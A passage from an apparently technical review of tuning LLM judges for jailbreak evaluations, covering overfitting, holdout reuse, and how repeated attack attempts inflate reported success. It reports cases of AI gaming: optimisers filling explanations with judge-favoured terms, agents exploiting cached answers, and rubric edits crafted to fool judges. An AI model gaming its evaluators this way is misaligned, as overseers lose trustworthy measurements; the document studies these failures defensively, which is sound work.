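Quinn and colleagues put more weight on the drop in false passes and say that the tuned prompt makes this mistake "about half as often", but a drop from 9 to 6 is a third. All three corrected cases were airline tasks, where false passes fell from 7 to 4 of 16 failures, while retail stayed at 2 of 36. In each case, the agent's closing message was confident but the transcript did not support it. A tuned rubric should make a judge check the transcript instead of trusting the agent's summary, so the direction of the result is believable even though the numbers are tiny.

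The judge is bad with either prompt. It misses 8 of the 10 real successes, and labeling every transcript a failure would be more accurate. The judge also gives each transcript a graded score. The AUC of these scores, which is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, was 0.500 with the seed prompt and 0.485 with the tuned one. Guessing gets 0.5, so the scores would be useless for guiding a search on these tasks.

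Tuning made the reported success rate slightly less accurate. The true rate was 16.1%. The seed prompt gave 17.7%, because its 9 false passes happened to nearly cancel out its 8 missed successes. The tuned prompt still missed 8 successes but had only 6 false passes, so it gave 12.9%, which is about twice as far from the true rate. Reducing one kind of error doesn't necessarily improve the reported rate if the other kind stays the same.

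Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use while a missed success only leads to a retry. That argument doesn't apply to attack evaluations, where a judge that misses real successes makes the target model look safer than it is.

RubricForge had less effect on the second benchmark, WebShop, where an agent shops for a product and a program grades how well the purchase matches the request. Of 47 failures, the judge wrongly passed 22, down from 23 before tuning. On 56 graded transcripts, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the program's rose from 0.37 to 0.41, but the average error of the scores also rose, from 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to the tuned prompt giving more decisive scores, such as 0.2 and 1.0. The tuner rewarded only correct yes-or-no verdicts, which did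 nothing to preserve the scores in between.

They also tried deleting the tuned τ-bench criteria one at a time. Removing the criterion about fulfilling the request added one false pass, removing the one about tool errors eliminated one false pass, and removing any of the other three changed nothing. Much of a tuned prompt may therefore have no effect on the results for a given test set, even if every line sounds sensible.

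### Held-out results for other judges

SPEAR's headline results look much stronger than RubricForge's. Lu and colleagues ran each optimiser seven times on three judges that check an AI hiring assistant's work against human labels. SPEAR's average kappa was 0.48 on job location, 0.56 on employment type and 0.90 on unsound inferences, compared with 0.26, 0.46 and 0.87 for GEPA. But these scores come from the same validation cases that the loop used to choose its prompts.

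Lu and colleagues also split the 130 validation cases in half, treated one half as a held-out test set, and scored the finished prompts on both halves. TextGrad, the third optimiser, also revises prompts in response to written criticism.

| Kappa, validation half → test half | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job location | 0.85 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.17 | 0.22 → 0.01 |
| Employment type | 0.82 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.16 |
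| Unsound inference | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 1.00 |

They count SPEAR as the best on the test half for two of the three judges. By their own figures, it is the best only on job location, because TextGrad scores slightly higher on unsound inferences. With 65 cases in each half, none of these rankings is secure. The best held-out evidence for SPEAR comes from sorting banking queries into 77 types, which isn't a judging task. On cases that no optimiser had used, SPEAR reached a kappa of 0.93, against 0.82 for GEPA and 0.79 for the seed prompt.

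The evidence for SPLICE has a similar gap. It beat the best earlier method on four of seven benchmarks and came within half a percentage point on the other three, but these benchmarks mostly test mathematics, reasoning and classification. Acharya and colleagues do mention one judging task, based on the HelpSteer2 dataset, where the simplest search they tried scored below the seed prompt. That search writes several rewrites in one round, keeps the best and discards the seed. Keeping the seed as a candidate takes no extra effort and prevents this, at least on the validation set.

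The clinical judges are the clearest case of prompt tuning that didn't help. Buckley and colleagues used GEPA to bring Qwen3-32B's grades closer to those of physicians. They tried up to 15 prompts per task and chose among them using separate validation cases. The results were inconsistent across tasks, and accuracy on questions about managing a patient's care fell from 72% to 63%. Fine-tuning the same model on the same physician scores improved results on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 points.

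Too little data may have been part of the trouble. The management task had two training cases, each with several questions, so dividing them by case leaves one for tuning and one for validation. GEPA also maximised the average closeness to the physician's score, while the reported accuracy counts how often the judge came within 10% of it, and a prompt can improve the first while worsening the second. I wouldn't conclude from this that prompt tuning can't work on clinical grading, but an evaluator with a few dozen labels should not assume that it will beat the original rubric. Fine-tuning the judge instead requires access to its weights, which rules it out for many commercial models.

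Adding labelled examples has had equally mixed results. Five examples helped Buckley and colleagues' judge on some tasks but lowered its accuracy on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Four examples nearly doubled the τ-bench judge's false passes.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) reports a more favourable result from tuning a judge that grades AstraZeneca's drug-discovery assistant. Five experts labelled the assistant's answers to 30 questions on four criteria, such as completeness and relevance. LabeledFewShot drew eight examples for the final prompt from 20 of the questions. On the other 10, the judge's average alignment with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

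That change is small. The judge gave 40 grades, covering ten questions on four criteria. An exact match earned 1 point and a grade one step off earned half a point, so the improvement amounts to five one-step corrections. The experts' majority vote also contained no negative examples for two of the four criteria, so we can't tell from this result whether the tuned judge catches failures on them.

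All of these studies tune the prompt once and then freeze it. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the material keeps changing. Its judges scored streams of 500 chatbot turns for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation. Human scores became available after each turn, and the program retuned the prompt six times along the way, using only earlier turns. The error figures therefore always come from turns the current prompt had not been tuned on.

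They compared GEPA, SIMBA, two ways of searching for good examples, and a simple method that rewrites only the rubric. This last method asks a strong model for 12 new rubrics, six written from scratch and six based on the current one, and keeps the best of the 13, counting the current one. No method was best in every case. The best choices for a GPT-5.4-nano judge differed from those for a Gemma 4 judge, and some expensive combinations did worse than cheaper ones.

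Kleinkop and colleagues then changed the mix of scores abruptly after turn 214. All 12 set-ups they tested lost some of their advantage over the seed prompt. On one type of stream, a version of the rubric method had cut the GPT judge's error by 58% before the change. The tuned prompt was 12% worse than the seed just after the change, 11% better after the next retuning, and 25% better by the end.

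Retuning as soon as errors rose helped in most of the settings tested. In the best one, GEPA's average error over the whole stream was 0.49 points on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.59 when retuning on a fixed schedule. This required an immediate human score for every turn, which few attack evaluations could get. Those evaluations do face the same kind of change, though, because the responses a judge scores shift as the attack develops.

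### Safeguards in the loop

Evaluators should keep the output format out of the tuned text. If the rewriting model can change it, much of the apparent improvement may come from producing answers that the program can read. Lu and colleagues found this on three of seven reasoning tasks, where the seed prompt specified the wrong answer format and scored about 1% on average. SPEAR raised that to 97%, mostly by correcting the format. On the other four tasks, SPEAR led GEPA by only three points. RubricForge avoids the problem by specifying the output (a verdict, a score and a one-sentence reason) in a fixed instruction separate from the rubric.

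The success criterion also needs protection from edits, and an instruction not to edit it isn't enough. Acharya and colleagues gave a movie-review classifier a rule to escalate any text that mentioned a film, then rewarded only accurate classification. The rule applied to 26% of the examples. Every version that allowed edits to the rule lost it, including one with an instruction not to edit it. These versions scored about 10 points higher on accuracy and about 17 points lower on a measure that included the rule.

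Although the rule's wording stayed frozen, the classifier followed it 66.8% of the time after tuning, down from 96.5%, because the text around it had changed. If a scoring prompt says that vague answers don't count as successes, evaluators should freeze that sentence and still check, on a few labelled vague answers, that the tuned judge applies it.

RubricForge counts any response that its parser can't read as a "fail", so that an error never becomes a pass. This is cautious when the judge is in use, but it can distort tuning. In the τ-bench validation set, 22 of the 26 cases were failures, so a rewrite that made every output unreadable would have scored 22 out of 26 and beaten the prompt that Quinn and colleagues selected. There is no sign that this happened, and their fixed output format makes it unlikely. Still, it is safer to count an unreadable output as wrong whatever the label, as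 Lu and colleagues do. Buckley and colleagues do the same for graded scores by replacing a missing score with the one farthest from the physician's.

Once the tuned judge is in use, there is no label to compare its scores with, so an unreadable output needs different handling. Counting it as a failed attack makes the target model look more robust, and counting it as a success makes the attack look stronger. Retrying is better, and Lu and colleagues recovered 107 outputs that way after hitting a provider's rate limit. Retrying won't always work in attack evaluations, because some judge models block harmful material. Even on drug-discovery questions, Claude Opus 4.7's content filter stopped 2 of Granqvist and colleagues' 30 cases. Evaluators should report how many responses the judge never scored.

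The instructions to the rewriting model matter too. Quinn and colleagues tell it to describe evidence a reader could observe in the transcript and not to mention the label. Someone can check a rule such as "The tool returned an error and the agent did not retry" on a new case. SPEAR tells its rewriting model not to use phrases such as "for this dataset", to give general concepts with two or three examples instead of long lists of phrases, and to include examples of what each rule does not cover. Rules written this way are easier for a person to audit, although a rule based on observable evidence can still be wrong.

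Finally, the loop can reject rewrites that improve the main score at the expense of another measure. SPEAR returns to its best prompt whenever the validation score drops, and it can enforce a minimum on a second measure. For one judge, Lu and colleagues set a minimum precision of about 0.80. An attack judge tuned on mostly failed attempts also needs a minimum sensitivity, so that it doesn't drift towards labeling every attempt a failure.

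## Overfitting the labelled cases

The highest-scoring prompt's score on the validation set is partly due to luck, because every prompt would have scored slightly differently on another sample of cases. That score therefore overstates how well the prompt would do on new cases, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

### How lucky the winner is

Suppose a scoring prompt agrees with the labels on 70% of all the cases it could meet. On a random sample of $n$ cases, its score has a standard error of

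$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

On RubricForge's validation set of 26 cases, the measured accuracy of a prompt that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the tuner compares ten such prompts, and they make their mistakes independently, the best score will be about 84%, which is 14 points too high. This is because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. With 400 cases, the standard error is 2.3 points and the best score is only 3.5 points too high.

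The multiplier grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen. Adding labels reduces the inflation more than trying fewer prompts does, but halving it takes four times as many labels.

Real candidates are not independent. They are rewrites of one another and mostly get the same cases right, so an easy sample raises all their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this by separating the sampling error that all the candidates share from the error specific to each one. Only the specific part inflates the winner's lead. For yes-or-no verdicts and equally good prompts, their model gives an inflation of about

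$$\kappa \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the multiplier and $d$ is the share of cases on which two prompts give opposite verdicts. Independent prompts that are right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of cases. For ten prompts, the inflation in percentage points is:

| Labelled cases | Independent prompts | Any two disagree on 20% of cases | Any two disagree on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
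| 26 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

RubricForge's six prompts scored between 17 and 20 on its 26 cases. The standard deviation was about 4 percentage points, compared with the roughly 9 expected from independent prompts. But the error that the prompts share can still put the winning prompt's score several points too high or too low.

If some of the prompts really are better, more labels also help the tuner find them. Suppose the true agreement of ten prompts has a standard deviation of 3 points, and their sampling errors are independent. With 26 cases, the top-scoring prompt will look about 15 points better than the average prompt but will really be only 1.5 points better. With 400 cases, it will look 6 points better and really be 3.7 points better.

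A small set can also hide a real difference between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that two prompts for checking whether sources support a claim were both right on 16 of 24 development cases but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out cases.

Hu and Tang measured the inflation in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank queries and solving maths problems. In each round the model produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. They then scored the final instruction on 600 items the loop had not used. When the loop selected on 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the 600. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

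They also tested GEPA, the optimiser behind RubricForge. With 16 validation items, the prompt for bank queries improved by 18.8 points on GEPA's own scores, but by 1.2 points on the 600 held-out items. The prompt for maths problems improved by 6.2 points on GEPA's own scores, but was really 0.9 points worse than the seed. With 256 validation items, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

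The prompts that GEPA found with 16 items were about as good as those it found with 256. Scoring a prompt on a small set uses less of the budget, which leaves more for trying other prompts. In the longer runs, GEPA collected 91 prompts with the small set and 9 with the large one. In the simpler loops, however, a larger selection set led to better instructions for sorting questions. A small validation set may therefore do little harm to the prompt itself, but its scores don't reliably show how much the prompt has improved.

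Accepting only rewrites with a statistically significant improvement did not solve the problem. On the question-sorting task, it reduced the real gain by 7 to 12 points compared with accepting any apparent improvement. A separate audit, which scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, worked better. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points takes a few hundred items.

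Evaluators can also estimate the gain due to luck in their own set of prompts without new labels. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, draw thousands of random resamples of the test cases and compute every prompt's gain over the seed on each one. They subtract each prompt's gain on the real test set, so that its average gain becomes zero, and record the largest remaining gain in each resample. The average of these maxima estimates how much the best prompt would gain by luck if no prompt were better than the seed. Every prompt is scored on the same resampled cases, so the method accounts for the correlation between prompts.

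They tried this on 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, measuring each prompt's accuracy on whichever of eight groups of comments it handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points over the seed, less than the 2.7 points expected from luck alone. The gain expected from luck was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test. An evaluator who tunes a judge to do well on its worst category of harmful request would face the same problem.

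### Choosing what to hold out

Fresh cases from the same source will expose a lucky winner. They won't expose a prompt that has fitted a peculiarity of the source, because the fresh cases share it. Each kind of overfitting needs its own held-out cases:

| What the prompt has fitted | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| The particular requests and responses | New requests from the same source |
| The labeller's habits | Labels from another person, or from a program |
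| The proportion of successes | Cases with a different proportion of successes |
| One target model's way of writing | Responses from target models left out of tuning |
| One family of attacks | Responses to families of attack left out of tuning |
| One judge model's reading of the prompt | The same cases scored by another judge model |

All the responses to one request should go in the same set. Otherwise, the rewriting model can write a rule specific to that request that also raises the validation score. Responses to the same request also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent responses. Suppose an evaluator has 400 labelled responses, ten for each of 40 requests, and the correlation within a request is 0.3. The usual formula for clustered samples divides 400 by $1 + 9 \times 0.3$, giving the equivalent of about 108 independent cases.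 The best of ten independent prompts would then appear almost 7 points better than it is, instead of 3.5.

If a scoring prompt has been fitted to one labeller's mistakes, its scores will still match that labeller's labels on new cases, however many are tested. A second labeller, preferably a person, should label a sample of the test cases without seeing the first labels.

**Proportion of successes.** *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a prompt for logic puzzles whose answers were usually yes or no and occasionally "unknown". Tuning had added a strongly worded instruction never to answer "unknown". The instruction was logically wrong, but a more correct version did worse on the test set. Testing an attack judge on cases with a different mix of successes and failures would reveal a similar bias toward the more common label.

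One target model may phrase its refusals in a characteristic way, and a scoring prompt tuned only on its responses may come to rely on that phrasing. The remedy is to leave at least one target model out of tuning. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) held out a model in a related setting, where an AI agent repeatedly revised a benchmark to make it harder for two models. After each revision, they also tested a third model and kept its results from the agent. With detailed human guidance, the agent built a benchmark on which the two models scored 44 and 51 out of 100. The third scored 39, so the benchmark was also hard for a model the agent hadn't tested it on. A judge needs the same check for attacks, with at least one whole attack family left out of both the tuning and validation sets.

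**Judge models.** Marchenko and Somov found four tuned prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group the seed prompt had handled worst. They then ran these prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the seed prompt. None of the four gains carried over, and two of the prompts did significantly worse than the seed on at least one of the new models. Luck can explain a lost gain, but Marchenko and Somov point out that it wouldn't produce a significant loss. An evaluator who replaces the judge model should therefore retest the scoring prompt, even if the new model is stronger.

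A prompt edit can also improve results on one kind of case while worsening them on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts for several small suites of tasks. On a suite that checked whether answers cited their sources, the number of cases Qwen 2.5 passed fell from 26 of 30 to 9. An average over all categories of harmful request could hide a similar drop in one category.

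Few labelled sets are large enough to hold out a model, an attack family and a labeller at once. One compromise is to tune the prompt several times, leaving out a different target model or attack family each time, and average the held-out results. That average measures how well the tuning procedure works, which isn't quite the same as how well the final prompt works.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts after tuning, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of labelled cases in two. For each split, it weights the prompts by their scores on one part and measures the weighted result on the other. This estimates how well choosing from the shortlist works on new cases, without relying on the score of a single prompt that may have scored highest by chance.

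### The PROCTOR field report

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automatic prompt optimisers in production. It is one practitioner's account of reviewing contracts and code, based on single runs and one family of models. It involves no attacks, and its data are not public, but it reports in detail what went wrong, including when the program being tuned was itself a judge.

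That judge rated directories of code from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had agreed on scores for 15 directories. A model scored another 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Wahi tuned the judge on the engineers' 15 directories, where it matched 12 scores exactly (80%). Across all 54 directories, it matched 28 (51.9%).

The 54 include the original 15, so the drop on the new directories alone was probably steeper. If the judge still matched 12 of the 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But a model, rather than the engineers, labelled those 39. The judge may have overfitted the first 15 directories, or its scores may have been closer to the engineers' than the labelling model's were. Having engineers score some of the 39 would help distinguish the two explanations.

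Wahi reports six versions of this judge, each scored on all 54 directories:

| Round | Change to the scoring prompt | Exact agreement | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.30% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.44% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on scores for backend memory leaks | 46.30% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.44% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap on scores for a common front-end fault | 42.59% | 0.72 |
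| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.85% | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric in rounds 2 to 5 brought no improvement. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only made the judge write its rationale before its score. According to Wahi, a judge that scores first will then write a rationale to justify the score. He concludes that a judge can ignore or dilute a rubric's advice but has to follow a fixed output order.

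The evidence for this is weak. Wahi reports a 9.3-point gain in round 6, but that is relative to round 5, the worst of the six rounds. The gain over the original rubric is 5.6 points, or three directories. If, for any two prompts, exactly one matched the label on 20% of the directories, the best of six equally good prompts would score about 5.5 points above average by chance. The average error also fell in round 6, and asking for the rationale first takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying. These results don't establish that rewriting a rubric is useless.

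In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without ratings, and the program reading its output gave every case a default score of 3. Human scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection step therefore promoted the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake. The error would probably have fallen on a held-out set with similar scores too. Counting unreadable outputs as wrong, or comparing every prompt with the best constant score, would have prevented this.

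In the contract work, the program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever it didn't find a particular piece of text. It wrongly gave this label to a contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The AI agent reviewing the contract correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. It was tuning the agent, but a judge's scoring prompt could lose a correct rule in the same way.

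Two other failures produced false gains without any overfitted rubric. In one, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not find defects any more accurately. In the other, agents found cached answers in their working directory and scored 47 out of 47. After Wahi removed the files, the score fell to 68.1%. He had noticed the problem because one of the 47 cases had a nonsensical reference answer that an agent would not reach by analysing the case. He now plants such cases and treats a perfect score as a warning. The same check should work for judge tuning, where a scoring prompt that matches a few deliberately wrong labels has probably memorised them.

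Wahi built PROCTOR in response. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts edits to the prompt and a third reviews them, but simple mechanical checks can overrule the reviewer. The reviewer looks for runs of about ten words copied from a training case, and checks whether a new rule would still be right if every case in the set were replaced. It accepts a limit taken from a published standard, but rejects the same limit if the optimiser inferred it from three cases that happened to exceed it.

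The reviewer is not reliable either. In roughly fifty rounds of tuning, it approved six edits that lowered performance, one of which cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. PROCTOR caught these by rerunning the evaluation. Wahi's best evidence that PROCTOR's gains carry over to new cases is a 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. His other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by at least 12 points.

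### Looking at the test set more than once

A test score is unbiased only if nobody has used the test set to choose or revise the prompt. An evaluator who tests ten finished prompts and reports the best score is using the test set as a second validation set, so that score is inflated as shown in the table above. Using each result to decide what to try next can inflate the score more, because later prompts are then fitted to the test cases. Dwork, Feldman and others began the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

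In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used pure noise to demonstrate overfitting to a reused held-out set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data.

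The analyst kept only attributes that passed a check on held-out data, so that data could no longer provide an independent test of the combined attributes. An evaluator would make the same mistake by trying new clauses for a scoring prompt one at a time, keeping those that help on both the tuning set and the test set, and then reporting the combined prompt's test score.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the held-out set only through a program. For each query, the program compares the results on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that there was no serious overfitting. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out result with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

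This worked in the experiment, but the formal guarantee requires far more labelled cases than are practical for judge tuning. The theorem needs about two million to give answers accurate to within 10 points at 95% confidence for ten scoring prompts, one of which may overfit. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use and chose looser ones in their experiment.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for machine-learning competitions in which people submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This prevents entrants from learning from small, accidental improvements.

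On a leaderboard that reveals every score, someone who submits $k$ sets of random guesses and combines the luckier ones can inflate their score on $n$ labels by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.4.

One version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. This would be easy to use in judge tuning if a colleague kept the test labels. With 400 test cases and two prompts that disagree on 10% of them, the margin is about 1.6 points, so the colleague would report a new score only if it beat the old best by more than that.

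Reusing a test set does not always lead to overfitting. Blum and Hardt reanalysed a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. They suggest that analysts who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one act much like the Ladder algorithm. But that leaderboard used 3,600 labels, several times as many as most judge-tuning studies have, and an automatic optimiser can react to much smaller differences than a person would.

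A good score on a public set of human labels, such as the 300 in JailbreakBench, becomes weaker evidence over time because many groups can tune their judges against the same set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound for the Ladder in which the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Rubric edits that a benchmark doesn't catch

Even an untouched test set can't show how well a judge scores kinds of cases the set doesn't contain. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two responses and choose the more helpful or the less harmful one. They searched for natural-looking rubric edits that preserved the judge's agreement with human labels on a benchmark but lowered it on a second, "target" dataset.

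They found such edits for all four pairs of datasets they tried. In the worst helpfulness case, the main judge, Qwen3-14B, stayed at about 73% agreement on the benchmark but fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on the target. In the worst harmlessness case, its agreement rose slightly on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target. The edited rubrics usually lowered other judge models' agreement on the target too. Reading the rubrics would not have revealed the problem, because both human and model reviewers tended to prefer the edited versions in blind comparisons with the originals.

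These edits came from a search for harmful ones. Ordinary tuning on the benchmark alone had smaller and less consistent effects on the same judge. Agreement on the target fell by 0.9, 1.5 and 4.7 points on three of the pairs and rose by 2.4 on the fourth. The large losses therefore show how much room a benchmark leaves for a rubric to change, but they don't predict the effect of ordinary tuning. An evaluator who tries many rubrics and favours those that make an attack look strong would be using some of that room, even if unintentionally.

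Ding and colleagues tested three defences. Adding a few correctly labelled examples to the prompt made little difference, and a majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points. Requiring the rubric to do well on a second benchmark worked better on three of the pairs. It cut the loss from 9.5 points to 4.3 in the worst helpfulness case but recovered nothing in the worst harmlessness case.

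Their experiments used pairwise preferences, so the size of the effect may differ for judges of attack success. But evaluators leave the same gap in validation when they check a judge on one public dataset and then use it on responses from a new attack. They can close it by having people label a random sample of those responses.

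## How attack search collects the judge's mistakes

A scoring prompt can do well on new cases and still badly inflate the success rate, because an attack search keeps the responses that score highly, including those the judge overrates. This is the winner's curse again, now in the selection of responses instead of scoring prompts. Suppose a search produces 20 failed responses that all deserve a 2 out of 10, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will average 3.9, and the search will develop that response further.

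With a yes-or-no judge and an any-of-$N$ rule, one false "success" verdict is enough to count the attack on a request as successful. If the target model never complies with the request, every "success" verdict is wrong, and each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to make that mistake.

### Repeated attempts

False successes accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as real ones. If the judge counts a failed response as a success with probability $f$, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ failed responses is $1 - (1 - f)^N$.

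Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a judge that errs on 1% of failed responses. With 50 attempts per request, it would report a success rate of 39.5% for an attack that never works. Other combinations look like this:

| False-success rate per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
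| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | about 100% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | about 100% |

To keep false successes below 5% of requests with 100 attempts for each request, the judge's false-success rate per attempt can be no higher than about 1 in 2,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require the judge to score about 5,800 labelled failures without error, but most labelled sets contain only a few hundred responses.

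Chao and colleagues chose their judge partly for its relatively low false-success rate, accepting that a cautious judge might understate the success of every attack. The rate on their examples was still 11.6%. At that rate, ten independent failed attempts at a request would produce at least one false success 71% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because most failed attempts end in flat refusals, which a judge rarely misreads.

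The judge's mistakes still distort the total when some attacks really succeed. Suppose attacks succeed on 5% of attempts for 10 of 100 requests and never succeed for the other 90. The judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-success rate of 1%.

| Attempts per request | Requests really broken at least once | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 67.0% |

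The true rate levels off at 10% because there is nothing left to break, while the reported rate keeps climbing.

The same problem arises in mathematics and programming when a program samples solutions until one passes a check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) notes that the share of passing solutions that are wrong depends on the model's ability and the checker's error rate, and does not formally depend on the number of samples. But heavy sampling makes very hard problems more likely to yield a passing solution, and passing solutions to those problems are the most likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when wrong solutions are penalized, the best number of attempts on coding problems was often below ten.

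Repeated sampling also finds real weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, none of their three evaluators counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% under Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric. One author read the responses by hand and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. This suggests that most of the rise under the StrongREJECT rubric was real and that more than half of the rise under phrase matching was not.

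### When the errors are correlated

A judge's errors are rarely independent. It may misjudge most responses to one request, or most responses of one kind. For a given average error rate, false successes then fall on fewer requests. Suppose the 1% average comes from a tenth of the requests, where the judge wrongly accepts 10% of failed responses, and the judge makes no mistakes on the rest. Ten attempts then produce a false success on 6.5% of requests, compared with 9.6% if errors were independent and equally likely on every request. With 100 attempts, the figures are 10% and 63%.

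This is only reassuring if the attack doesn't use the scores. A guided search moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, so the judge's average error rate rises as the search runs. If a fifth of the search's attempts come to produce a kind of failed response that the judge always accepts, ten more attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one false success.

Random and consistent errors also need different remedies. Asking the judge again helps with random errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of LLM judges in general, repeated each question 50 times and found that verdicts flipped 14% of the time on average. A single verdict matched the consensus 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%.

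*The Great Pretender* (2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks by counting a success only if the judge accepts the response on every one of several separate readings. If the judge wrongly accepts a borderline response on 10% of readings, the chance that it does so five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. The rule also misses some real successes, since one that the judge recognises on 90% of readings passes all five only 59% of the time. A response that the judge misreads every time will still pass, so *The Great Pretender* goes too far in concluding that whatever passes every reading is genuinely harmful.

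One attack in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark shows how large a consistent error can get. Across 150 combinations of request and target model, phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0% and the fine-tuned classifier gave it 62.7%, the highest of eight attacks on both measures. The StrongREJECT rubric gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one target model, they found that 31 made no attempt at the harmful task. The attack reliably produced failed responses that phrase matching and the classifier counted as successes, so repeated scoring would not have corrected the error.

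### One classifier, two sets of responses

HarmBench's fine-tuned judge can look accurate or useless depending on who chose the responses it is tested on. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested it and three general models given a short scoring prompt on 596 responses from HarmBench's own validation set, each labeled by three people. A majority of the labelers judged 270 of the responses (45.3%) to be successful attacks. The last two columns below are calculated from Gao's figures.

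| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | False-success rate | Share it counts as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16.0% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The classifier was right on 90.1% of the responses, the highest accuracy of the four. The prompted judges missed so many successful attacks that the same responses would look like a serious or a minor vulnerability depending on which of these judges scored them.

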